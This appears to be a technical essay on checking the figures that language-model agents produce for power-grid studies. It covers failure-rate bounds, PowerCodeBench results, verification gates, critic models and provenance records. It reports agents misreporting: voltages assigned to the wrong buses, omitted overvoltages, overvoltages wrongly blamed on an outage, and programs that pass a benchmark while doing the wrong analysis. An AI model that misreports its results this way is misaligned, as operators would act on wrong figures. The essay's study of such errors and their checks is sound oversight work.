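Neither agent failed in these tests, but that doesn't mean that their failure rate is zero. If each request has a probability $p$ of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

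For 20 charging days the bound is 13.9%, so an agent that misread one day in eight could still have made no errors in the test. Counting all 100 runs as independent would lower the bound to 3.0%, but the five runs of each day involve the same cars and times. A model that reads them correctly once will probably do so again, so the repeats add less evidence than 80 new days would.

The 160 power-flow cases give an upper bound of 1.9% on each model's failure rate. The cases differed in their loads and generator settings, so they tested how the models handle data more than how they interpret requests. To show that fewer than one request in 1,000 goes wrong, a company would need about 3,000 independent requests without a failure. The true failure rates may be far below these bounds, but the bounds apply only to requests like those tested, and control room operators will make other kinds.

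### Correct answers to the wrong question

The solver works on the task state $h$, which the language model has derived from the request $x$. If $h$ doesn't match $x$, the solver can correctly solve a different problem from the one requested. The calculation still converges, the power still balances at every bus, and the written answer still agrees with the solver's output.

This can happen most simply when the agent solves the wrong case. PFAgent keeps its network model in memory during a conversation, and the user can change loads or disconnect lines. An engineer might disconnect a line in the model to study an outage, then later ask for the present voltage at a substation. Unless someone has reconnected the line in the model, PFAgent will calculate the voltage with the line out. PFAgent saves snapshots and has an undo function, but these help only if the engineer remembers the change.

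A missing constraint can be just as hard to notice. Suppose a user of the charging agent tries out a site limit of 80 kW, although the real site can supply only 50 kW, and the model carries the 80 kW limit into the next request. The optimiser will schedule more energy and correctly label the schedule optimal. A checker that takes its limit from the same request will pass it. To catch the error, the checker needs its own copy of the limit from a source that the model can't change.

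Sometimes the user doesn't state the constraint. The engineer who asked about the 14-bus network gave no voltage limits, but the agent's call used limits of 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. Before the 2025 blackout, Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, or 1.0875 p.u. Only one of the three reported buses would have exceeded that limit.

Rojas and colleagues recommend defining each tool's inputs, units, required fields and error messages in advance. Software can then reject a call that lacks a value or has text where a number should be, but not one that gives a valid line number for a different line than the operator meant. A simple safeguard is to print the case, the changes made to it and the limits beside every answer, so that the person who asked can spot a misunderstanding.

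### How often models mistranslate a request

The charging and power-flow agents choose from a short list of prepared functions. The model can instead write its own program for each request, which is more flexible but leaves more room for mistakes. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) measures those mistakes with PowerCodeBench, a set of 2,000 requests in ordinary English. They cover 15 kinds of analysis on 39 networks, the largest with more than 9,000 buses.

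In one task, the language model must write a program that finds the most heavily loaded line in a high-voltage test network, adds a parallel circuit to it, runs a power flow in pandapower and reports the loading of transformer 5, which is 68.062%. An answer counts as correct if the program runs and its result matches that of a reference program, with a tolerance of about 1% for most quantities. Because pandapower does the calculation, nearly all the failures come from translating the request into code.

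Wu and colleagues tested ten models that a utility could run on its own computers and four mid-priced commercial ones, all without tools or extended reasoning. The table lists the four commercial models, then the two largest of the other ten. The second column of scores gives the results when the prompt included relevant extracts from pandapower's documentation. For the third, the model also had up to three chances to repair its program.

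| Model | First attempt | With documentation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24% | 50% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11% | 41% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 40% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 13% | 51% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 15% | 57% | 66% |

The last column somewhat overstates how well the models would do in practice. During repairs, the benchmark flagged wrong numbers but did not supply the right ones. A utility could do this only if it had another source to compare against, such as a second solver or field measurements. Without that feedback, these six models scored 1 to 9 points lower.

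Most first attempts crashed because the program called a function that doesn't exist or used a real one incorrectly. These failures are fairly harmless, since an operator won't mistake an error message for a voltage. The programs that ran are more worrying, because only about half of those written by models with at least 32 billion parameters returned the right answer. The other half generally returned a wrong number, even though a trusted solver had been involved.

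Two power engineers reviewed 100 failures from across the experiment, including some that remained after documentation and repairs. About 60 involved pandapower's functions, and another 28 were engineering mistakes, such as using the wrong network or leaving out an analysis the request called for. Documentation helped much more with the function failures than with the engineering mistakes. Every model also did worse when the request described a piece of equipment ("the most heavily loaded line"), as people in a control room often do, than when it gave the equipment's number.

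Wu and colleagues then examined programs that had returned the right number. In a sample representing their recommended set-up, they estimate that about one in five had done the wrong analysis. Some had skipped a change to the network, and others had read from the wrong table. For example, a program that never adds the new parallel circuit will still pass if that circuit hardly changes the loading of transformer 5.

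A tolerance ten times tighter would have rejected about 40% of these false matches, along with less than 2% of the sound ones. Automatic checks on the program's behaviour detected about 90% of the false matches, but more than half of their alarms were false. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using the checks to decide which programs an engineer should review first, and having an expert review every result that is critical to operations.

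These scores don't measure how often PFAgent or the charging agent fails, since neither writes its own code. They may also understate what the best models could do in late 2026. With extended reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4-mini's first-attempt score on a sample of 200 tasks rose from 25% to about 40%.

GPT-4o made no errors with a few prepared functions, while newer models failed on most first attempts when they had to write the whole program. PowerCodeBench's tasks are harder and more varied, so the type of interface explains only part of the gap. The gap is still a reason for a utility to use prepared functions wherever the questions are predictable. But someone has to write and maintain those functions, and the agent can't answer questions they don't cover.

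### Who computes and who checks in other grid agents

Several other groups have built agents for grid studies. GridMind, Grid-Agent and X-GridAgent, all from 2025, leave the calculation to pandapower. According to Rojas and colleagues, they differ mainly in what happens after the calculation. The table also includes eGridGPT, a platform from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies.

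| System | Who computes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| GridMind | pandapower, for optimal power flow and N-1 studies | No separate gate; relies on the solver |
| Grid-Agent | pandapower, in an isolated test environment | A validation agent, without a rule for safe failure |
| X-GridAgent | pandapower, with a knowledge base for documents | No separate gate; relies on the solver |
| PFAgent and the charging agent | pandapower and CVXPY | An explicit gate with safe failure |
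| eGridGPT | Control-room tools, called by code that the AI writes | A simulated copy of the grid, then the operator |

The first four rows call for some caution because Rojas and colleagues chose the criterion and their own agents do best on it. They also describe GridMind elsewhere as separating planning from validation, which is hard to reconcile with the verdict that it has no separate gate. The systems have no test in common, so nobody can yet say whether an explicit gate leads to fewer wrong figures in practice.

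Rojas and colleagues gave three requests about a 39-bus network to both X-GridAgent and their own contingency-repair agent. They present the results as agreement, and the two agents did report the same connections, shortest path and losses (43.64 MW). But one request also asked for the active power on line 11, which X-GridAgent reported as about 323 MW. The other agent reported only the line's loading, 67.2%, and its output stated that the exact flow would require more data, although a power-flow solution includes that flow.

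The repair agent had also worked out the losses in its own text by subtracting total load from total generation. The subtraction was correct, but a strict reading of the rule forbids it, because the model is supposed to let the tool calculate physical quantities. A developer could avoid this by having the solver return the losses directly. Otherwise the gate has to recalculate every sum and difference that the model works out itself.

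The program that connects eGridGPT's tools has more freedom. In an example from *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), an operator asks for a transient analysis, which simulates the moments after a disturbance. The AI writes a Python program to fetch the files and run the simulation. If the results show cascading outages, it writes another program to study how changing generation or switching lines could help. This approach is much closer to PowerCodeBench than to PFAgent, so the translation errors Wu and colleagues found are a more direct concern. Choi and colleagues also propose training a generative model to do state estimation itself, which would move part of the computing from the solver to the AI.

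eGridGPT uses a digital twin, a simulation that combines a model of the network with real-time measurements, partly to evaluate whether the AI's response is accurate and valid. The laboratory's simulator can run a model of the western North American grid with almost 16,000 buses, far larger than the networks in the agent tests. In a related slide deck, *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024), the operator makes the final decision.

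A digital twin could catch some errors that a second run of the same case would repeat. If the AI loads yesterday's network, its results won't match live measurements, provided the twin doesn't take its data from the file the AI chose. Choi and colleagues are describing a design, so a utility would have to test how many errors the twin catches before relying on it. Even a perfect twin would miss some mistakes. If an operator asks about the loss of one line and the AI studies the loss of another, the twin will confirm the result for the wrong line.

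## Checks a figure must pass before it is reported

A figure can go wrong before the solver runs, during the run, or afterwards when the language model writes up the result. The verification gate has to cover all three stages. Rojas and colleagues define it as a function of the request $x$, the context $c$, the tool outputs $z$ and the draft answer $y$:

$$\mathcal{V}(x, c, z, y) = (b, \rho), \qquad b \in \{\text{pass}, \text{fail}\}, \quad \rho \in \mathbb{R}^m$$

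The gate tests $m$ conditions and returns a residual for each one in the list $\rho$. The verdict $b$ is a pass only if every residual is within its tolerance, so one bad figure is enough to block the answer. In practice the work falls into five steps:

1. Check that the inputs are complete, plausible and in the right units.
2. Read the solver's status.
3. Test the result against the equations and the operating limits.
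4. Compare the figures in the written answer with the solver's output.
5. Release the answer, or report that there is no valid result and why.

The order of the checks matters because a later check can pass for the wrong reason if an earlier one has failed. For instance, the voltages in an answer can match those from a run that never converged.

### Inputs and units

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) list mixed units and mismatched per-unit bases among the errors that can pass from code into results and then into engineering judgement. Their review, *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, comes from the research institute of China Southern Power Grid. Such an error could escape notice at bus 3 of the IEEE 14-bus test network, for example, where the load is 94.2 MW, or 0.942 p.u. on a base of 100 MVA.

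If a program reads a 94.2 MW load as 94.2 per unit on a 100 MVA base, the load becomes 9,420 MW. The network cannot supply that much, so the solver fails and someone looks for the cause. If the program instead reads 0.942 per unit as 0.942 MW, the load almost disappears. The solver converges easily and power balances at every bus, so neither check reveals the error.

A check on the total would catch this second mistake. The loads in PSCAD's *IEEE 14 Bus System* (2018), a technical note for users of a simulation program, add up to 259 MW. With the error at bus 3, the total falls to about 166 MW. A control room could likewise compare the total of its load figures with its metered demand.

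Missing data need a separate check. *14 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (Christie, 1999) warns users that the case has no line limits. A program that treats a missing limit as no limit will find no overloads, however much power the lines carry. It should report that it has not tested for overloads, rather than that there are none.

### What the solver's status means

Rojas and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of a solver run:

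| Status | Meaning | What the operator should see |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The solver found the best solution to the problem it received | The result, if it passes the other checks |
| Infeasible | No solution satisfies all the constraints | A statement that the constraints conflict |
| Not converged | The solver stopped without a solution | A statement that there is no valid result |

A plain power flow has nothing to optimise, so it either converges or doesn't. Rojas and colleagues consider reporting a non-converged case as optimal the most damaging mistake, and recommend counting such cases separately. A solver that stops without converging may still hold the values from its last iteration in memory, and these look like any other set of voltages.

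Non-convergence doesn't show that the grid is about to fail, but it can be a sign of real trouble. A two-bus example from Texas A&M University's *ECEN460 Spring2026 Class14* (2026), a set of lecture slides, makes this easy to see. One line with a reactance of 0.1 p.u. supplies a load of 200 MW and 100 Mvar, and the voltage at the supply end is 1.0 p.u. The voltage $V$ at the load must satisfy

$$V^4 + (2QX - 1)V^2 + X^2(P^2 + Q^2) = 0$$

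with $P = 2$, $Q = 1$ and $X = 0.1$. The usual solution is 0.855 p.u. If active and reactive load both grow by more than about 55%, the equation has no real solution, because the line can't deliver that much power. No solver could converge, and the failure would be a warning of voltage collapse. But a solver can also fail on a healthy network if it starts from a poor guess. The status is the same in both cases, so the system should report only that it has no result, and an engineer has to find out why.

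A status of "optimal" can also mislead. The charging optimiser's schedules were optimal even on days when some cars left without enough energy, because the problem allowed shortfalls at a penalty. The status applies to the problem as written, which may be less strict than drivers would want.

### A power-balance check on bus 3

Once the solver has converged, the gate can test its result against the circuit laws. Bus 3 of the 14-bus network is a convenient place to do this by hand. The machine there generates no active power, so the whole load of 94.2 MW must arrive over two lines, from buses 2 and 4. About 70.9 MW arrives from bus 2 and 23.3 MW from bus 4:

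$$70.9 + 23.3 - 94.2 = 0.0 \ \text{MW}$$

The PSCAD note includes a solution from PSS/E, a commercial power-flow program, which can confirm these values. It gives the load as 0.942 p.u. and the flow between buses 2 and 3 as 0.709 p.u., or 70.9 MW. But it gives 23.7 MW for the line between buses 3 and 4, which would make the total 94.6 MW. The note lists that flow at the bus 4 end, and the line loses the extra 0.4 MW as heat, so only 23.3 MW reaches bus 3.

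The same trap is larger on the other line. From the voltages, angles and line data in the note, about 73.2 MW leaves bus 2, of which 2.3 MW is lost on the way. A checker that used the sending-end flow would find

$$73.2 + 23.3 - 94.2 = 2.3 \ \text{MW}$$

and reject a correct solution. Ross (2016), in *Newton-Raphson Power Flow*, a student report from the University of Washington, gives 0.001 p.u. as a common threshold for convergence. On a 100 MVA base that is 0.1 MW, so the false mismatch is 23 times the threshold.

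A checker with only one flow per line would make this mistake throughout the network. In the PSS/E solution, the lines and transformers lose 13.4 MW. Spread over 14 buses, that loss would give even a perfect solution an average mismatch of about 1 MW. GPT-5.4's residual was 1.2 MW when it solved variants of this network unaided, and a residual that small reveals little about the solution's accuracy unless the checker had the flow at both ends of each line. The residuals of 61 to 95 MW on the 118-bus network are far too large to explain this way.

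If a checker reports many false mismatches, it is better to fix it so that it uses the flow at the correct end than to raise the tolerance to 3 MW. The higher tolerance would let correct solutions pass, but it would also pass real errors of almost 3 MW at every bus.

Total line losses can also be checked against the difference between generation and load. In a five-bus example, NPTEL's *Load Flow Results*, from an Indian online engineering course, adds up the losses on all the lines and gets 3.6 MW, which equals the 174.6 MW generated minus the 171 MW of load.

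Rounding limits how tight the tolerance can be. Three values rounded to the nearest 0.1 MW can be out of balance by up to 0.15 MW even if the solver's own values balance exactly. The gate should therefore run the balance check on the solver's unrounded output.

### What a balanced result can hide

The power-flow equations can have several solutions. In the two-bus example, voltages of 0.261 and 0.855 p.u. both satisfy the equation, and the Texas A&M slides show that a solver can reach the lower solution if its starting guess is low. *Numerical Polynomial Homotopy Continuation Method to Locate All The Power Flow Solutions* (Mehta, Nguyen and Turitsyn, 2014) reports 30 distinct solutions for the 14-bus network. All of them pass a balance check. A very low voltage is usually easy to spot, and comparing the result with recent measurements helps identify the solution that matches the real grid.

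A result may also balance for a network slightly different from the intended one. Ross's program converged on the 14-bus case in three iterations, but it put bus 7 at 1.056 p.u. The case file posted in reply to Yunus in the MathWorks forum thread *IEEE 14 bus Power flow code* gives 1.062. The difference is probably because Ross's branch data have no field for transformer tap ratios, which set how far a transformer raises or lowers the voltage. The upper limit in the posted file is 1.06 p.u., so leaving out the tap ratios would hide an overvoltage. A balance check wouldn't detect the omission, because the gate would use the same network data as the solver.

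A balance check also passes when the language model has given the solver the wrong problem. If the model left out a constraint, for instance, the solver may find a cheaper solution that nobody can use. The gate therefore needs its own list of required constraints.

Finally, power-flow equations don't include time, so they give only the steady-state voltages and flows after the grid has settled. When a line trips, generators may swing against one another and lose synchronism before the grid settles, in which case it never reaches the state the solver calculated. Meng and colleagues stress that power-flow results alone can't establish that a system will remain stable after a disturbance.

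If an operator asks whether the grid would survive the loss of a line, a power flow can show only whether voltages and flows would be within limits once the grid had settled. A dynamic simulation is needed to show whether it would settle at all. A developer can build this distinction into the gate by listing which claims each tool can support, so that the gate rejects the word "stable" when only a power flow has been run.

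### When a violation is the answer

Rojas and colleagues place voltage limits, energy shortfalls and power balance in the same group of constraint checks, and the gate passes only if every check passes. Taken literally, this rule would block some of their own results. PFAgent's list of overvoltages would fail because the voltages are too high, and the optimal charging schedules would fail on busy days because some cars leave short of energy.

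The gate has to handle power-balance checks and limit checks differently. Power must balance in any valid solution, so a mismatch should always block the figure. A voltage above its limit may be real, and an operator who asks about the state of the grid needs to see it. But if the system is proposing a new schedule or setting, a broken limit should block the proposal.

To evaluate a system over $N$ runs, Rojas and colleagues calculate its feasibility rate:

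$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{feas}_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if run $i$ passes every constraint check and 0 if it doesn't. For the charging site with its 50 kW limit, a schedule that peaks at 51 kW therefore lowers the rate as much as one that peaks at 77 kW. For this reason, Rojas and colleagues also record the largest violation in each run.

### Comparing the answer with the solver's output

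A correct result can still become a wrong answer when the language model copies it. Rojas and colleagues measure faithfulness as the share of figures in the answer that match the tool's:

$$\mathrm{Faith} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_k - z_k| \le \epsilon_k\,\big]$$

Here $r_k$ is a figure in the answer, $z_k$ is the matching value from the tool and $\epsilon_k$ is the tolerance. The example tolerances are 0.001 p.u. for voltages, 1% for line flows and $0.01 for costs. An answer with nine correct figures out of ten scores 0.9, which may look good in an evaluation, but the gate must still block it.

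Some developers rely on instructions instead. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) tell their agent "Never fabricate solver outputs; always call tools for numerical data", and write that their design ensures the agent doesn't make up numbers. The instruction probably reduces errors. But while a comparison in software applies to every answer, a language model can fail to follow an instruction, and the operator won't know when it has.

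A tolerance check can miss a violation near a limit. A voltage of 1.0504 p.u. exceeds a limit of 1.05, but an answer that rounds it to 1.050 passes because it is within 0.001 of the true value. Software should therefore test the solver's unrounded value against the limit.

A percentage tolerance can be too strict for small flows. The PSCAD note compares active-power flows on 17 branches from two programs, PSS/E and PSCAD. The flows differ by more than 1% on six branches, though never by much more than 0.5 MW. On one branch the PSS/E flow is zero, so a 1% tolerance would allow no difference. A minimum tolerance in megawatts avoids rejecting answers over differences that don't matter.

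The answer must also match each figure to the right piece of equipment. A checker that only looks for 1.062 somewhere in the tool's output will pass an answer that gives this voltage for the wrong bus. Even a strict comparison would have accepted PFAgent's shifted bus numbers, because the tool's output contained the same numbers.

A larger gap in the formula is that it checks only the figures in the answer. If the solver finds three overvoltages and the answer reports only one of them, correctly, the score is still a perfect 1. An answer that says "all voltages are acceptable" contains no figures, so $K$ is zero and the score is undefined. The gate should therefore also count how many of the violations in the solver's output appear in the answer. A simpler remedy is to have ordinary software print the complete list of violations next to the model's explanation.

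Neither remedy helps if the tool's list is incomplete. For example, PFAgent requested a limit of 1.05 p.u., but the list of overvoltages omitted bus 1, which is at 1.06 p.u. That is exactly the limit in the posted case file, and the three voltages on the list are all above it. Unless the published example is abridged, the tool may have used the file's limit instead of the requested one. If the tool also returned the limit it had applied, the gate could detect such a discrepancy.

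### A second language model as a critic

Some agents use a language model, often the same one with a different prompt, to review the draft before releasing it. Rojas and colleagues consider such a critic useful for finding numbers that don't trace back to the solver, but they don't accept it as a replacement for the gate, because it is also a language model.

A critic helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model misreports a figure in 2% of its answers and a critic misses one error in five. If the two fail independently, 0.4% of the answers are reported with a wrong figure. If the critic tends to miss the errors the model makes, perhaps because both misread the same confusing table, the rate stays close to 2%.

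A critic from another company may still not be independent. Models from two companies made nearly the same large voltage errors on the 57-bus network, so agreement between models is weak evidence of a correct answer.

A critic can still detect problems that a numerical check can't, such as an explanation that answers only half the question. One sensible arrangement is to let the critic block an answer but never approve one that has failed a numerical check. A critic that blocks too many answers will delay good ones, so its objections also need testing.

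### Safe failure

When a check fails, the message to the operator should not include the solver's last guess or an estimate from the language model, since someone in a hurry might use either. Meng and colleagues recommend gathering more evidence when data are missing, giving an explanation and reviewing the task when the case is infeasible or the tool is unsuitable, and referring the request to a person when it involves a safety judgement.

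Rojas and colleagues define the safe-failure rate as the share of failed checks after which the system withholds its figures:

$$\mathrm{SFR} = \Pr\big[\,\text{abstain} \mid \mathcal{V}(x, c, z, y) = \text{fail}\,\big]$$

Software that controls what appears on the screen can withhold every answer that fails a check, unless the software has a bug. If the language model has to make that decision instead, someone needs to measure how often it withholds the answers that fail.

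The safe-failure rate is hard to interpret without the number of failures. Suppose one system fails 100 checks in 1,000 requests and withholds 99 of the answers, while another fails five and withholds four. Their safe-failure rates are 99% and 80%, but each released one answer it should have withheld. The rate also excludes errors the gate missed, because those answers count as passes.

### Retries

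A failed check doesn't always have to end the request. Rojas and colleagues let the agent retry a limited number of times to correct a badly formed call or repair the set-up. PFAgent stops after eight rounds by default.

GridDebugAgent, a contingency-repair agent, changes the settings of a simulated network, runs the power flow again and checks for remaining violations, for up to 50 iterations. It removed every violation in 17 of 39 scenarios on networks of 14, 30 and 57 buses. A language model that could propose only one repair, without running a simulation, did so in three. The agent's success rate fell from 62% on the smallest network to 23% on the largest, while its average number of tool calls rose from 13 to 42.5.

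But the agent is allowed to reduce customers' demand. A case counts as repaired if the power flow converges with no violations, so a repair that cuts off customers scores the same as one that lowers a generator's voltage setting, although these are very different recommendations for an operator. On a retry, correcting a unit or giving the solver a better starting guess does not change the problem being solved, but changing a load, a limit or the network does, and the system should display any such change with the result.

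Retries also give a wrong result more chances to pass. If the gate accepts 2% of wrong results and an agent produces eight different wrong results, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.98^8$, or about 15%. The chance may be higher if the agent sees why each attempt failed, since it can keep adjusting the result until it passes.

They take time as well. Rojas and colleagues add up the time for the language model, the tool and the verification over all $n$ rounds:

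$$\mathrm{TTV} = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\tau_{\mathrm{llm},k} + \tau_{\mathrm{tool},k} + \tau_{\mathrm{verify},k}\right)$$

The charging agent took about 30 seconds for up to three rounds, or roughly ten seconds each. At that pace, eight rounds would take about 80 seconds. That is acceptable for a planning study, but an operator dealing with a fault may need to know much sooner that no answer is coming.

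### Success on every trial

Language models can respond differently to the same request, so one successful run doesn't show that the next will succeed. Rojas and colleagues recommend running each scenario $k$ times and counting the share of scenarios in which every run is feasible. For $S$ scenarios this is

$$\mathrm{pass}^k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\prod_{t=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{feas}_{s,t}]$$

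If each run succeeds with probability 0.97, independently of the others, the chance of ten successes is

$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$$

A system that succeeds on 97% of individual runs would fail at least once in ten runs about a quarter of the time. To have a 97% chance of succeeding on all ten, it would need a success rate of about 99.7% on each run.

The calculation assumes that every scenario is equally difficult. If the system always fails on 3% of scenarios and never on the rest, its average and its score over ten runs are both 97%. A large drop between one run and ten therefore suggests that the model is inconsistent, while a small drop suggests that it can't handle particular requests, which a developer can look for and fix.

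As defined, the measure depends only on feasibility, so a run in which the solver is right but the model copies the wrong voltage still counts as a success. For a system that reports to operators, it would make more sense to require a pass on the full verdict $b$ every time.

### When the gate rejects too much

A gate that rejected every answer would be useless, but its safe-failure rate would be 100% because it would never release a wrong figure. Rojas and colleagues' measures do not include the share of correct results that a gate withholds, so anyone evaluating a gate needs to measure that separately.

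Even a low rate of false rejections can be a problem in a control room. If the gate wrongly rejects 1% of 48,000 contingency results a day, the volume in the earlier example, operators will see 480 false failures, or one every three minutes on average. They already have many alarms to handle, and would probably start to ignore the messages or look for a way to bypass the gate.

False rejections also build up as developers add checks. If an answer has to pass 50 independent checks and each wrongly fails one correct answer in 1,000, the gate will reject almost 5% of correct answers. Operators will need some of these urgently, so they need a way to run the study directly in the solver when the gate withholds a result.

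A company can set the tolerances by running the gate on past results that engineers have confirmed, and on copies of those results with deliberate errors, such as a swapped bus, a missing violation or a load in the wrong units. The confirmed results show how often the gate rejects a good answer, and the altered copies show which errors it misses. Testing on the confirmed results would expose the false mismatch at bus 3, and the company could correct the checker before operators learned to distrust it.

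## What must be recorded with each figure

A line loading that passes every check at 14:30 may be out of date by 14:40 if an operator has opened a breaker, even though the number on the screen looks the same. Whoever reads it later needs to know when the data arrived, which lines were in service and which network model the solver used. These details are part of the figure's provenance, which also includes the software, its settings and any approvals.

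Provenance is different from correctness. GPT-4o's correct answer to the three-load exercise had no provenance, because nobody could rerun a calculation to confirm where the number came from. A line loading, on the other hand, can have a complete record and still be wrong because somebody typed the wrong rating into the network model. The record doesn't prevent that error, but it lets another engineer repeat the calculation and find it. The company can then look up every other figure that used the same rating.

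Rojas and colleagues require that every reported figure be traceable to the output of a trusted tool. This exposes figures that the language model made up, but not a rating taken from the wrong edition of a manual, because that error happened before the tool ran.

### Four kinds of record

Meng and colleagues also want the record to include the documents and assumptions behind the calculation. They sort the material into four kinds.

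| Kind of record | What it holds | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The original text of a standard, manual or event report, with its version and scope | A limit that has no source, or that applies somewhere else |
| Modelling | Network connections, demand assumptions, units and per-unit bases | A study that answers a different question from the one asked |
| Execution | The actual case, script, solver settings and output, including failed runs | A figure that nobody can reproduce, or that came from another run |
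| Governance | Permissions, tool calls, human interventions and approvals | A change or release that nobody with authority agreed to |

Suppose a system reports a line at 92.4% of its rating, and engineers later discover that the line was overloaded. They would start with the evidence record, to see whether the rating came from a current document. If the solver calculated 1,155 A, a rating of 1,250 A gives 92.4%, but a revised rating of 1,100 A gives 105%. If the rating was right, the modelling record might show that the study assumed a parallel line was in service when it was out for repair. They could use the execution record to rerun the case and check whether it gives 92.4%. The governance record would show who had accepted the assumptions and released the result.

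The four records have to refer to one another. An engineer might approve a study at 14:00, and the agent might rerun it at 14:20 with a different load. An approval that names only the study would seem to cover both runs. If it includes the run number, it clearly covers only the first.

Meng and colleagues also want companies to keep failed runs, because reporting only the successes makes an agent look more reliable than it is. The number of attempts matters to an operator too, since each retry gives a wrong result another chance to pass.

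The scheme comes from a review of research practice, and its designers acknowledge that it still needs testing and that evidence from real deployments is limited. Nobody seems to have measured whether the records reduce the number of wrong figures that people act on. The argument for keeping them is that each kind of error is hard to find without the matching record.

### A record for one line loading

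The line and all the values in the example record below are fictional. The question was how heavily circuit 2 of a double line would be loaded if circuit 1 tripped.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Value and unit | 92.4% of normal rating (1,155 A out of 1,250 A) |
| Equipment | Ashby–Norton 220 kV line, circuit 2, asset number L-0417 |
| Time of data | State estimate of 14:30:00 UTC, 3 September 2026 |
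| Time of calculation | 14:31:12 UTC |
| Network model | Operations model 26.9, with switching up to 14:29 |
| Outages assumed | Circuit 1 (simulated loss); transformer T3 at Norton (under repair) |
| Source of rating | Line rating schedule, edition 7, summer values, effective 1 May 2026 |
| Solver and settings | AC power flow, release 4.2, Newton–Raphson, generator reactive limits on |
| Residuals | Largest active-power mismatch 0.0004 MW |
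| Quality of inputs | 2 of 2,310 readings entered by hand, neither at Ashby nor at Norton |
| Checks passed | Inputs, convergence, power balance, agreement of answer with solver output |
| Approver | Named shift engineer, 14:36 UTC, for the 15:00 switching plan only |

A loading is the ratio of current to rating, so the record needs both numbers. At a winter rating of 1,400 A, the same current would be a loading of 82.5%. Without the rating, an engineer comparing September's loading with January's couldn't tell whether the current had changed or only the seasonal rating.

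The outages need separate entries because one was simulated and the other was real. If T3 returns to service at 14:45, the figure no longer describes the grid, and an operator who knows about T3 can see that from the record. The same field would also show a line left disconnected in PFAgent's model after an earlier study.

The residual is the least informative entry for this purpose, because it would be just as small if T3 had been in service all along.

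An approval covers a particular use at a particular time. The shift engineer's agreement to use the figure in one switching plan doesn't make it suitable for a planning report in November. If nobody has approved a figure, the field should state that, because a reader could mistake an empty field for a display fault.

Ordinary software should fill in every field except the approval, copying the values from the tool call and the solver's output. A language model could fabricate a plausible release number or time as easily as a plausible voltage. For the same reason, the software should insert the figure, the equipment name and a link to the record into the answer, leaving the model to write only the surrounding sentence. The log of tool calls can also support the security monitoring that government agencies recommend.

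A figure can also lose its record in an agent's memory. Agents keep notes of earlier steps and, in some designs, of earlier tasks. Rojas and colleagues warn that when the notes outgrow the space available, an agent may drop or paraphrase items without warning. They also advise against ever storing a value as established fact if it came from a run that failed verification. A simple precaution is to store the record's number in the notes and make the agent fetch the figure again when it needs it.

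Even a control room that simulates the loss of 1,000 elements every 30 minutes can document every result in full. All 1,000 results in a run share the same data, model, solver and settings, so the software can store those once and add a short entry for each simulated loss. That comes to 48 full records a day rather than 48,000.

### The right voltage at the wrong bus

The 14-bus test network has an unusually well documented history. It represents part of the American Electric Power system in February 1962. Christie entered it in a standard file format in August 1993, from what he calls a "much-Xeroxed" paper copy, and warned that he had not run a power flow to check the answers. In September 2004 somebody converted the file for MATPOWER, a free power-system package. Pandapower's developers then converted it again for their solver and adapted the nominal voltages, according to *Power System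 Test Cases* in the solver's documentation.

The last conversion also introduced a second set of labels. The 1993 file numbers the buses from 1 to 14, but the converted network indexes them from 0 to 13. According to pandapower's *Bus*, the software gives each new bus an index one higher than the highest existing one, unless the user chooses another, and the name is optional. In the converted network, the name field holds the original number, so the bus with index 5 has the name 6.

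The standard case data confirm that PFAgent's list of three overvoltages used the index:

| Voltage reported (p.u.) | Agent's label | Bus that has this voltage in the standard data | Voltage at the bus the agent named (p.u.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.070 | Bus 5 | Bus 6 | 1.020 |
| 1.062 | Bus 6 | Bus 7 | 1.070 |
| 1.090 | Bus 7 | Bus 8 | 1.062 |

None of the three voltages matches as labelled, but all three match if the labels move up by one. The values are reproduced accurately but assigned to the wrong places.

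The label "bus 5" is the easier error to notice, because that bus is at 1.020 p.u., well within limits, and has no generator that an operator could use to lower its voltage. The real overvoltage is at bus 6, on the other side of a transformer. The label "bus 7" is more deceptive, because bus 7 does exceed 1.05 p.u. An engineer who checks it for an overvoltage will find one, and may not ask why the reading is 1.062 instead of 1.090. The answer omits bus 8, which has the highest voltage on the network.

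A second published example mixes the two sets of labels. A user asks GridDebugAgent, the contingency-repair agent, to disconnect line 2-3 and report any violations. Rojas and colleagues don't name the network, but the voltages match the 14-bus case. The agent correctly disconnects the line with index 2, which runs between buses 2 and 3 in the standard numbering. It then reports overvoltages at "buses 5 and 7", which are buses 6 and 8 in the same numbering. Because line 3-4 also exists, a reader who noticed the shift and added one to every number could mistake it for the disconnected line.

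The agent's final answer wrongly attributes the two overvoltages to the outage. PFAgent had found the same 1.070 and 1.090 p.u. with every line in service, because the machines at buses 6 and 8 are set to hold those voltages. A record that included the pre-outage result would have shown that the outage did not cause the overvoltages.

The repair is also puzzling. The agent lowers the voltage settings of generators 0 and 1 to 1.05 p.u. and then finds no violations, but in the standard data these are not the generators at buses 6 and 8. The data list the machines in bus order (1, 2, 3, 6 and 8), so the first two are at buses 1 and 2, or at buses 2 and 3 if the count leaves out the machine at bus 1, which pandapower treats separately. The agent may have used a version of the case with a different order, or the printed example may not be an exact log. Readers could tell which if the record had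 given the bus name of each generator.

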